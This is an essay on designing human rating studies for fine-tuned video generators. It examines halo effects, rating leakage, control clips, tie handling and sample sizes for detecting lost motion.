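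The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues object mainly to graded scores, where one person's 3 may be another's 4. Pass/fail labels avoid most of that problem by asking for less detail, so raters could agree perfectly that a dancer moves in both clips and miss that she is slower in one. A pairwise choice could detect the slowing, though raters would agree less often when the difference was small. None of *SoliReward*'s three criteria covers the amount of motion, so its method would need another question to detect lost motion.

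Shorter clips might be easier to agree on because fewer things happen in them, but Wu and colleagues' segment labels are only weak evidence for this. On matched pairs, labellers named an overall winner about a third of the time. When they judged one-second segments, more than 80% of pairs had at least one segment with a winner. However, a five-second clip gives labellers five chances to name a winner, so if the segments were independent, a winner in just 28% of them would be enough to reach 80%.

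Wu and colleagues also tested whether people label short segments more accurately. They reduced each pair's segment labels to a single majority verdict and trained a generator on those verdicts. Its VisionReward motion score was 0.645, close to the 0.652 from training on whole-clip labels. This is some evidence that shorter clips don't make labels much more accurate, but the test compared generators, and raters could agree more without changing a generator's score.

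In *LoCoT2V-Bench*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three experienced annotators score a sample of longer videos on several qualities. Their automatic score for visual quality correlated at 0.71 with the annotators' scores, while the one for dynamic quality, which combines the amount of change with its smoothness, correlated at 0.54. These correlations don't measure agreement between the annotators. The lower figure could mean that the annotators disagreed more about motion, or only that the automatic score is worse at measuring it.

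### How much does disagreement cost?

If separate motion ratings did turn out noisier, a developer could still learn from them. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of noise on training by reversing some of their segment labels at random. These are VisionReward scores on VideoJAM-bench:

| Segment labels used in training | Text alignment | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, unchanged | 0.863 | 0.376 |
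| 20% reversed | 0.846 | 0.368 |
| 40% reversed | 0.782 | 0.250 |
| Half as many labels, unchanged | 0.806 | 0.305 |

Randomly reversing a fifth of the labels did less damage to these two scores than discarding half of them. The experiment used matched pairs, so it provides little evidence about noise in motion ratings specifically.

Random rating errors do less harm than shared ones because they don't all push the generator in the same direction. If every rater prefers the clean video of a motionless dancer, they agree perfectly, but training on their choices will still remove the dance. A halo effect can also make separate motion ratings agree for the wrong reason, if all the raters score motion higher because the image looks clean.

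## How far does one rating leak into another?

The halo effect gets its name from a paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920). In ratings of employees at two large companies, he found that the marks for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all highly correlated. He concluded that raters saw each person as "rather good or rather inferior" in general and let that feeling influence every mark. Army officers showed the same tendency when they rated their juniors, although the army had told them to judge each of four qualities independently.

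An early textbook, *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, gives some of Thorndike's figures. In ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. It's hard to believe that the more intelligent cadets really had so much better physiques, but we can't rule it out from the ratings alone.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argue that correlations like these can't even show that the effect exists. People with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. Raters may also like traits that tend to occur together. In the paper's example, a football player likes hearty manners and brawn, while a drama student likes wit and a lean face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of personality and looks will correlate, even if neither rating affects the other.

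In one experiment, 118 students each watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same teacher, a French-speaking Belgian with a pronounced accent. In one interview he was warm and respectful towards students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. Students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, and the average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of those who saw the warm version found his accent irritating, compared with the great majority of those who saw the cold one.

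The teacher might have smiled more in the warm role. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. The difference in the main experiment must therefore have come mostly from what he said. Silent videos couldn't be used to check his accent, which may have been softer in the warm version.

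The leakage was large. The published test statistics imply that, in standard deviations, ratings of the man's appearance shifted a little over half as much as liking for him did, and ratings of his mannerisms and accent shifted a little under half as much. But students were asked how appealing each feature was, and their liking for the man could easily affect their answers. "Which clip moves more?" is a more factual question, so a general impression may affect the answer less.

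### Why a high correlation doesn't prove halo

Later researchers distinguished true halo, a correlation that exists because the qualities actually go together, from illusory halo, which raters add. A 1993 review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, found the two so hard to separate that it proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found that researchers hadn't agreed on a definition of halo.

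Some of the correlation between visual quality and temporal consistency in *VideoScore*'s human ratings could be a halo effect, but some defects belong in both ratings. For example, a hand that melts into a sleeve looks wrong in a single frame and changes shape between frames, so it deserves a low score on both.

The real correlation between motion amount and visual quality may well be negative, because clips with strong motion often have more artefacts. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* reports that automatic scores for dynamic degree tend to correlate negatively with many of the other automatic scores. A rater's general impression can't cause this correlation, because separate programs produce the scores, although some of those programs give still clips higher scores by design.

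A halo effect would push the correlation the other way, because raters who liked a clip would score it higher on everything, including motion. The two influences could cancel out, so the near-zero correlation between *VideoScore*'s ratings of dynamic degree and its other ratings doesn't prove that there was no leakage.

*VideoScore*'s test clips show a hint of such a pattern. A simple measure of how much the frames differ from one another correlated at 0.32 with the raters' scores for dynamic degree and at −0.31 with their scores for visual quality, so clips that changed more tended to look worse to the raters. Without any halo, we might therefore expect a slightly negative correlation between dynamic degree and visual quality rather than none. But this is weak evidence of leakage because the measure also counts flicker, which raters weren't supposed to reward as motion.

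In a trial with 100 clips, raters agreed more on dynamic degree than on any of the other four axes (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62), so random scoring of dynamic degree probably doesn't explain the low correlations.

The correlation between ratings is also a poor guide to the true correlation between qualities. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlation varied widely. Only extreme differences in it reliably changed the correlation between the ratings. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* explains how ratings can correlate less than the true qualities do, even when raters have a halo effect. Inaccurate ratings weaken the correlation, and can do so by more than the halo strengthens it.

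### Changing one quality at a time

A better test is to alter one quality of a clip and ask separate groups of raters to judge the original and the altered copy. This is the logic of Nisbett and Wilson's experiment applied to the clip of a dancer:

| Change to the clip | Ratings that should change | Rating that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the frames slightly | Visual quality | Motion amount |
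| Play it at half speed | Motion amount | Visual quality |
| Repeat one typical frame for the full length | Motion amount, and text alignment if the prompt asks for action | Visual quality |

The blurred copy is the most useful for studying lost motion. The dancer moves exactly as far as in the original, so if raters say she moves less, something other than her movement must have influenced their answer.

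Each of these changes can affect more than the quality it is meant to alter. Heavy blur can hide a small movement of the fingers. Half speed can introduce stutter if the program shows each frame twice. A frozen frame gives raters more time to notice a bent arm, which could lower the visual quality rating without any halo effect.

Some suitable clips already exist, such as the frozen copies from the *DenseDPO* study and the clips that Cheng and colleagues blurred for training. People could rate either set alongside the originals, one axis at a time.

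### How much leakage would hide the loss?

The earlier invented example shows what leakage could do. In that example, fine-tuning lowers motion amount by 1.0, but improvements elsewhere raise the overall score by 0.8. Suppose that a share h of each motion rating comes from the rater's general impression and the rest comes from the motion itself. The difference that raters report is then

observed difference = −1.0 × (1 − h) + 0.8 × h

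With the same logistic formula as before, this gives:

| Share from general impression, h | Observed difference in motion | Motion choices won by the fine-tuned clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 0.1 | −0.82 | 31% |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | 39% |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 48% |
| 0.56 | about 0 | 50% |
| 1 | +0.80 | 69% |

At h = 0.3, raters still report a loss of motion, but less than half of the real loss. At h = 0.56, they report no loss. At h = 1, the motion question measures only overall preference, and the fine-tuned clip wins 69% of the time on both.

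Leakage distorts the motion rating far more than the others. At h = 0.3, the observed gain in visual quality is 0.66 instead of 0.60, and the gain in temporal consistency is 0.59 instead of 0.50. Mixing in the general impression changes these two ratings little because they improved by about as much as the overall score did, whereas motion got worse.

Even moderate leakage also makes the loss harder to distinguish from chance. A study needs about 20 independent comparisons for its result to fall two standard errors below 50% if the true win rate is 27%, about 80 if it is 39%, and about 1,600 at h = 0.5.

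Leakage can hide the lost motion in the motion rating only if raters prefer the fine-tuned clip overall. If they gave motion a weight of 1.5, the overall difference would be −0.4, and the motion rating would still show the loss with any amount of leakage. Leakage is therefore worst when the overall preference also hides the loss, which is when a separate motion rating would be most useful.

These values of h are assumptions, but the altered copies could provide an estimate. Blurring a clip lowers the general impression but doesn't change the motion, so if it lowers the overall score by 1.0 and the motion rating by 0.3, h is about 0.3. The shifts that Nisbett and Wilson found would correspond very roughly to values between 0.4 and 0.6, but their questions were about how appealing a person was.

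The formula also assumes that the leakage comes from a general impression. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of Three Causal Models of Halo Rater Error*, tested whether leakage comes from a general impression, from a single striking quality that influences the other ratings, or from raters failing to tell the qualities apart. They found the general impression the most defensible explanation but called for tests with other rating methods. If visual quality alone leaked into the motion rating in the invented example, the loss would disappear at h = 0.63 instead of 0.56, so the choice between the first two explanations makes little difference here.

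An estimate of leakage from one set of clips may not apply to another. In a laboratory study, *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, Murphy and Anhalt (1992) found that the average stability coefficient for halo errors was only 0.20 when the behaviour changed, and 0.18 when the people changed as well. Halo errors were moderately stable only when raters judged the same people doing the same things. Raters who show little leakage between motion and visual quality on portraits may therefore show more on dance clips.

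### What happens when the form has no question about motion?

Leakage can also occur because a form leaves something out. Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, had panellists repeatedly rate two sweetened drinks over 90 seconds, one of which also contained an aromatic flavouring. The flavouring raised the sweetness ratings, but the increase was smaller when panellists could also rate flavour than when they could rate only sweetness.

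In halo dumping, people who notice a quality but have no scale for it express it on a scale they do have. The halo effect is different because a rater's general impression, rather than one particular observation, affects the ratings across the form.

Some rating forms still have no question about how much motion a video contains. In *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026), 33 participants scored each video on spatial quality, temporal quality and match with the prompt. Temporal quality covered consistency, smoothness, flicker and stutter, but not how much the person moved.

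The taste experiments suggest that a rater who notices that the dancer barely moves might take points off for smoothness or text alignment, because such forms offer nowhere else to record it. The developer would then see lower scores but might misread them and try to fix stutter in a clip that has none. This is only a prediction, and if the rater liked the clean image, a halo effect would raise the same scores. The two effects could cancel out and leave no sign of the lost motion.

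A simple test of this prediction would give half the raters the current form and the other half the same form with an extra question about the amount of motion. If dumping occurs, the second group should rate the stiller clip higher on smoothness or text alignment, because they can report its stillness separately.

Two other results from Clark and Lawless suggest how such a test might go wrong. Panellists who had used both scales in an earlier session still inflated sweetness when they later had only the sweetness scale, so practising on a fuller form may not be enough. In one of the studies, adding the flavour scale also lowered the sweetness ratings of plain sugar, which had no flavouring. Clark and Lawless suggest that panellists may have wrongly divided a single sensation between the two scales. If video raters do something similar, adding a motion question could lower the other scores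 on every clip. Those scores wouldn't be comparable with scores from the shorter form, and the test would have to include clips that lost no motion.

Dumping also may not extend far beyond taste. *The Scent of Attraction and the Smell of Success* discusses whether dumping could explain why a pleasant fragrance changes how people rate someone else. An earlier study of that effect had considered and discounted this explanation.

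### Do the usual remedies work?

The oldest remedy is to rate everything on one axis before starting the next. *Procedures in Employment Psychology* recommends this for rating workers, and *VBench* similarly has people compare clips on one axis at a time. Other studies, including the one with 33 participants, collect several scores for each video at the same time.

A test with an AI judge gives this remedy mixed support. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), a different group from the *DenseDPO* researchers, had the model Qwen3.5-27B score videos on reasoning quality (whether the video shows the right outcome), temporal consistency and visual aesthetics. The judge gave all three scores in one response or each in a separate call.

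| Result | All axes together | One axis per call |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reasoning and temporal consistency | 0.770 | 0.384 |
| Correlation between reasoning and aesthetics | 0.741 | 0.495 |
| Rank correlation with human scores | 0.626 | 0.562 |
| Pairs in which the judge chose the human favourite, ties excluded | 67.6% | 64.6% |

Asking for each score in a separate call made the judge's scores much more independent, but they agreed less with human scores. Wu, Cui and colleagues suggest that human raters often give correlated scores too. Their fifteen annotators entered all three scores for a video on the same screen, so the human scores may also contain a halo effect. A judge with a similar halo effect would match them better without being more accurate.

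Noise could also explain the drop in the correlations, because random error added by each separate call would lower both the correlations and the match with people. By a rough calculation, enough noise to explain the whole drop would lower the match to about 0.55, close to the reported 0.562. The experiment therefore can't show that separate calls removed halo. It is even weaker evidence about human raters or about motion amount, which wasn't one of the axes.

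Another precaution is to use different raters for each axis, so that a person's rating of visual quality can't influence their rating of motion. Everyone still sees the whole clip, though, so a general impression can influence both groups. If clean frames make most people overestimate movement, people who rate only motion will overestimate it too. The case for using different raters is based on reasoning about the halo effect, not on a measured reduction in leakage.

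Researchers also commonly randomise the order of the questions. If the first answer influences the later ones, random order spreads that influence over all the axes but doesn't remove it. Wu, Cui and colleagues randomised the left-right placement of the videos, which protects against a preference for one side of the screen but not against halo.

Hiding the prompt can stop one kind of leakage, because a rater who doesn't know that the dancer should be wearing red can't mark her movement down for a blue dress. *VBench* uses a milder version in its video quality question, which is whether the video looks good "without considering alignment with the text prompt". Liu and colleagues' reward model scores visuals and motion without the prompt, but that change alone may not explain its improved agreement with people. Neither approach stops clean frames from raising a motion score. People also need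 the prompt to judge whether a clip has as much motion as it should.

Clear instructions take little effort to write and may help. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters fall back on general impressions when definitions are vague. Training their raters raised agreement, but agreement could also rise because raters shared the same general impression. *VideoScore*'s raters were told to consider only the amount of change when rating dynamic degree, which may have kept those ratings separate from the others. But no comparison group rated the same clips without that instruction, so dynamic degree may simply be easy to rate separately.

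Thorndike's army ratings show that telling raters to judge each quality independently isn't always enough. One reason is that people may not notice when one rating influences another. When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of the students whether how much they liked the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said it hadn't. Other students who had seen the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A rater who sincerely reports ignoring the clean frames may still have given the dancer credit for movement that wasn't there.

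## How should a study be built to catch lost motion?

Clean frames may persuade raters that a nearly motionless dancer is moving, so a study needs both a question about motion and some clips for which the developer already knows the right answer. The design here is based on published protocols where possible. The known-answer clips for raters and the test for an acceptable loss are proposals, and the timings and rates of pay are assumptions.

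Suppose a developer has a base model and three checkpoints, which are copies of the generator saved early, midway and at the end of fine-tuning. Raters compare each checkpoint with the base model, which takes three pairings instead of the six needed to compare all four versions with one another. Several checkpoints are worth the extra work because a loss of motion that grows with training is hard to attribute to chance. For each prompt, all four versions start from the same random noise, as the two generators in the *Diffusion-DRF* study did, so the noise doesn't favour any of them.

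### Choosing the prompts

The study needs one set of prompts that call for action and another that doesn't, with each set scored separately. Averaging the two would make a loss of motion harder to detect. If the checkpoint wins 27% of motion comparisons on action prompts and 50% on calm ones, the average is 38.5%. That is half as far from 50% as the action result, so detecting the loss takes about four times as many comparisons.

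*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* offers about 800 prompts, split roughly equally into five grades from static to very high dynamics. GPT-4 assigned the initial grades and six people refined them. A study can draw its action block from the top two grades and its calm block from the bottom two. The same paper found that the prompts in VBench and EvalCrafter lean heavily towards little movement, so a study that relied on them could easily understate a loss of motion.

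High dynamics in that collection can also mean changes of scene, which are little evidence of whether a dancer is dancing. Wu and colleagues' instructions for GPT-4o help because they exclude slow motion, time-lapse, aerial shots and scenes with more than five main subjects. A person should still read the result, because one of the good examples in those instructions is an acrobat holding a handstand, who should hardly move.

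About 280 action prompts and 80 calm ones would be a reasonable size, for reasons that the sample-size formula below makes clear.

### One question for each rater

The developer assigns each rater at random to one of six questions:

- Overall preference: which clip is better, all things considered?
- Motion amount: which clip shows more of the movement that the prompt calls for?
- Motion smoothness: which clip's movement is more continuous and free of jerks?
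- Temporal consistency: in which clip do people, objects and the background better keep their identity and shape?
- Visual quality: which clip has clearer frames with fewer visible flaws?
- Text alignment: which clip better matches the prompt?

For the motion question, raters should count only movement the prompt calls for, so a high jump beats a low one, but flailing arms and wobbling fruit don't count. Raters will need examples of each case. The smoothness question needs an extra answer, "too little movement to judge", because otherwise a frozen clip could win just because nothing in it moves.

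An otherwise careful study can miss lost motion if it doesn't ask annotators to judge motion. In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eight annotators compared a fine-tuned generator with its base model on 200 prompts, using three clips per prompt from each model. They didn't know which model had made each clip, and they judged only text alignment.

Random assignment keeps a rater's answer to one question from influencing their answer to another. Recent protocols only partly prevent this influence. *MSAVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video with sound, had 30 experts judge overall quality and a second group of ten judge three specific metrics. *MSBench* (2026) also ran separate studies for overall preferences and detailed ratings, but the same five annotators gave all the detailed ratings.

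If each rater answers only one of the questions, the developer can't find pairs where someone preferred the stiller clip despite noticing the lost motion. Raters in the overall group can therefore answer the motion question for some of their pairs after they have finished everything else, when it can no longer affect their overall choices. Their motion answers may lean towards those choices, so this check is more likely to undercount hidden losses than to exaggerate them.

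### Training and paying the raters

Zhang and colleagues trained their raters with written guidance and worked examples, which is a good approach to follow. They also warn that raters recruited by a laboratory tend to favour new models. The people who fine-tuned the generator shouldn't rate its clips, and nobody should know which clip came from which version.

With twelve raters for each question, one person's work might look like this:

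| Type of pair | Number per rater |
|---|---|
| Base model against a checkpoint | 90 |
| Pairs that another rater also judges | 10 |
| Controls with known answers | 10 |
| Pairs with matched motion | 10 |

Together, the twelve raters judge each of the 1,080 ordinary pairs (360 prompts and three checkpoints) once. No rater should see the same prompt with two checkpoints, because they might recognise the base model's clip. The ten shared pairs measure agreement between raters. *MSBench* does this with even fewer ratings. Its three annotators divided 540 pairs between them, with only 30 pairs judged by all three.

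If a pair takes 18 seconds, each rater works for 36 minutes, and the 72 raters need about 43 hours in total. At $15 an hour, that costs roughly $650 plus training. Zhang and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.05 a task. Their 76 workers averaged 131 tasks, which matches five judgements on each of 2,000 pairs, so the judgements cost about $500 before any platform fees. But each task involved six questions, and a worker who took 40 seconds per task would have earned $4.50 an hour.

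### Frozen and slowed copies

Raters who answered "about the same" every time would put each checkpoint level with the base model on motion, and a developer might conclude that fine-tuning had done no harm. Controls guard against this. They come from base-model clips that show the requested action throughout:

- A frozen copy goes up against the original.
- A half-speed copy goes up against the same clip at full speed.
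- In the hardest control, the half-speed copy stays clean while the full-speed copy has a slight blur.

In all three controls, the right answer to the motion question is the clip that moves more. The third control imitates the effect of fine-tuning, which reduces motion and makes frames cleaner, so it shows whether cleaner frames are affecting the answers.

The developer can halve the speed of a five-second clip at 24 frames per second without adding stutter. The full-speed version uses every second frame, the half-speed version uses the first 60 frames, and both play at 12 frames per second. Both versions last five seconds and repeat no frames. The slow version shows only the first half of the action, so a clip whose only jump comes at the end is unsuitable.

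The developer should set the passing marks in advance, perhaps 95% correct for frozen copies and 80% for each kind of half-speed pair. Twelve raters with ten controls each give 120 answers, or 40 for each kind of control. That is enough to show that a question fails badly, but not to measure its accuracy precisely. If raters get 36 of 40 right, the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%.

The developer can also use frozen copies to identify inattentive raters and drop their answers under a rule set beforehand. The developer shouldn't use the slowed copies this way, because removing everyone who missed them would make the question appear to work better than it does.

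If raters answering the motion question miss the lost motion in the control videos, an even result can't show that a model has kept its motion. The question can still reveal a loss, because raters who overlook some lost motion may notice the rest. Even easy cases should be tested, since VisionReward, a reward model, preferred frozen copies about 70% of the time.

### Pairs with matched motion

The other axes need a separate check. If raters find a checkpoint more temporally consistent than the base model, its clips may be better drawn or may just contain less motion. Wu and colleagues' method for making matched pairs can distinguish between these explanations.

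The developer starts with a real video x that played no part in the fine-tuning and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy video = (1 − η)x + ηε

Here η is the share of noise. The generator starts removing noise from that point instead of from pure noise. With 40 steps and η = 0.75, it skips the first ten, which would have set the broad movement. Wu and colleagues drew η at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair. In their examples, slow videos came out clean even at a high η, while difficult movement needed a lower one.

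Both clips in a pair must have the same η. When Wu and colleagues tried unequal values, raters usually preferred the clip that kept more of the real video. A generator trained on those pairs quickly learned to tell winners from losers, but its videos didn't improve.

Wu and colleagues made both clips with one generator, but in this study the base model should restore one noisy copy of a real video and the checkpoint should restore the other. The two clips will then have nearly the same movement, which an optical-flow score can confirm. If the checkpoint still wins on temporal consistency, at least some of its gain is real. If its advantage disappears, much of the gain in ordinary pairs may have come from reduced movement, although restoring a real video is also easier and leaves less room for improvement.

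These pairs also test whether a clip's cleanness affects how raters judge its motion. Raters judging motion should split about evenly or call a tie. If they consistently favour the checkpoint's cleaner clips, the halo effect is the likely reason.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Take a test of whether the checkpoint's win rate p differs from 50%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of independent comparisons it needs is

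n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. In the invented example of lost motion, the checkpoint won 27% of motion comparisons without a halo effect and 39% (38.7% before rounding) when 30% of each motion rating came from a general impression.

| True win rate | Motion tested alone | Threshold divided among four axes | Threshold divided among five axes |
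|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 35 | 50 | 52 |
| 38.7% | about 150 | about 215 | about 225 |

Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of axes keeps the chance of any false alarm across them at 5% or less. With five axes, 280 action prompts leave some margin above the 225 needed. The developer can also name motion as the main question before the study and test it at the full 5% threshold.

These numbers apply only to independent comparisons. Sixteen people who judge the same two clips all react to the same flaw, such as a bent arm, so their answers give the developer less information than sixteen answers about different clips would. Clips from the same prompt are also similar, and a rater who dislikes fast movement brings that dislike to every comparison.

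Repeated prompts and annotators made the result in *Diffusion-DRF* much less precise than its number of judgements suggests. About 4,400 of its 9,600 judgements named a winner, and the fine-tuned generator won 63% of those. The 95% confidence interval, allowing for the repetition, was 56% to 70%. If all 4,400 judgements had been independent, it would have been about 61.6% to 64.4%. The actual interval is as wide as one from about 180 independent judgements.

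For several ratings of one pair, a simple formula gives the equivalent number of independent ratings:

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of ratings and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.32, close to the agreement on motion among Zhang and colleagues' trained laboratory raters, five ratings of the same prompt count as about 2.2. One rating for each of five different prompts would count as nearly five. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough budget, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones.

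Using too few raters is also risky because each person's habits then affect a large share of the answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need a larger budget once the analysis accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. For a set of comments rated for toxicity, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 on one measure. Video may differ, but twelve raters per question is closer to a minimum than a comfortable number.

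The analysis should account for both repeated clips and repeated raters. One method is to draw prompts and raters at random, with replacement, recalculate the win rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting win rates is the 95% confidence interval. *CineForge* (2026), which evaluates long generated stories, averages the ratings for each video, then averages the two videos made from each story, and treats the story as one observation. This accounts for repeated clips but not repeated raters.

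### Counting ties

The result depends on how the developer counts ties. In *Diffusion-DRF*, where 54% of judgements were ties, the fine-tuned generator's win rate is 63% without ties and 56% if each tie counts as half a win. Zhang and colleagues use a third method, the Rao-Kupper model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula with a parameter for how readily raters call a tie.

A study of lost motion should publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and count each tie as half a win in its main result. Dropping ties could make a rare loss look common. If a checkpoint lost motion in nine pairs, gained it in one and tied in ninety, its win rate would be 10% without the ties and 46% with them counted as half-wins. *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026) forces a choice on text faithfulness, quality and dynamics. Doing so in this example would replace the ninety ties with guesses.

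Ties also mean that the study needs more pairs. If 54% of comparisons tie, it takes about 76 to get 35 with a winner.

Splitting the tie option in two helps show why a pair tied. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) offers "both good" and "both bad" instead of a single tie. For motion, the options could be "both have enough" and "both have too little". If most ties are of the second kind, the base model's videos also had too little motion, so the study can't show much about what fine-tuning removed.

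### Deciding whether motion was kept

Suppose a checkpoint wins 47% of 200 independent motion comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 54%, so the difference from 50% isn't significant. But a true win rate of 41% would also fit the data, so the result doesn't show that motion was kept.

The developer should therefore decide before collecting any ratings how low a win rate is acceptable. If the limit is 45%, the checkpoint passes only when the whole confidence interval lies above 45%. For a checkpoint that truly matches the base model, these are the comparisons needed for an 80% chance of passing, if there are no ties:

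| Lowest acceptable win rate | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 190 |
| 45% | about 780 |
| 48% | about 4,900 |

A checkpoint can pass despite a real loss. If it wins 47.5% of 2,000 comparisons, the interval is roughly 45.3% to 49.7%, which shows a small loss within the limit. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive and the study needs more prompts.

If raters' general impressions leak into their motion ratings, a lenient limit can let a larger loss of motion pass. In the invented example, a loss of 0.4 would produce a win rate of 40% if raters judged motion alone. If 30% of each rating came from a general impression, a loss of about 0.9 would produce the same win rate. Running the third control in a pilot can help set a safer limit. Raters compare a clean, slightly slowed base clip with a slightly blurred base clip made from different noise. If the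 developer considers that slowdown unacceptable, the limit has to be above the slowed clip's win rate.

Testing several checkpoints raises the chance that a bad one passes. If five checkpoints each have a loss exactly at the limit and a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 12%. The developer should use the first round to pick a checkpoint and then confirm it on new prompts. MotionBench and VideoJAM-bench have 547 action prompts between them. With two pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, these would count as about 840 independent comparisons, just enough for a 45% limit if differences between raters add little uncertainty.

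### Adding an optical-flow score

An automatic measure of motion makes the human result easier to interpret. A continuous score is better than VBench's dynamic degree, which only counts clips above a threshold. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* defines one such score, optical flow strength, as the average movement of all pixels between neighbouring frames, averaged over the clip. The developer can compare this score prompt by prompt, and the half-speed controls should score about half as high as their full-speed versions.

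| Motion raters | Optical flow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Report a loss | Falls | Fine-tuning removed requested movement |
| Report no loss | Falls | Less flicker or camera movement, or a halo effect |
| Report a loss | Holds steady | The subject moves less while the camera or background moves more |
| Report no loss | Holds steady | Motion probably survived, if raters passed the controls |

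The second row is the hardest to interpret because, on calm prompts, less flow may just mean that the fruit has stopped wobbling. The controls help, and so does watching the clips with the largest drops in flow.

### Which design makes the best use of ten hours?

Assume that a rater needs 12 seconds to watch a pair and 6 seconds for each answer. *CineForge* records the median annotation time, and a pilot that did the same would give better numbers. This is what ten hours of rating could buy for one checkpoint if every pair had a different prompt:

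| Design | Pairs | Motion win rate it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference only | 2,000 | None, because nobody rates motion |
| Overall preference and motion, with separate raters | 1,000 | 45.6% or lower |
| All six questions, one rater per pair | 750 | 44.9% or lower, but with more risk of leakage |
| All six questions, with separate raters | 333 | 42.3% or lower |

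Overall preference is enough when the developer only wants to know which version people like better. Collecting more comparisons doesn't make overall preference better at detecting lost motion. In the invented example, 2,000 comparisons would only confirm that raters choose the fine-tuned clip 69% of the time.

Adding one motion question is enough when the developer mainly wants to know whether fine-tuning removed movement. It is also the only design with separate raters that can test a 45% limit within ten hours.

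All six questions are worth asking when a developer needs to know what fine-tuning changed, such as whether a loss of motion came with better limbs or only with steadier backgrounds. Asking all six takes more labour or a more lenient limit. *Anti-Prompt* (2026), a study of protecting images from unwanted animation, merged four dimensions into two to reduce participants' mental effort. Merging questions can save time here too, as long as the amount of motion still has its own question.

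The two larger designs work well in sequence. The developer can ask all six questions about the three checkpoints in the first round, then in the second round ask only about overall preference and motion for the checkpoint they hope to release.
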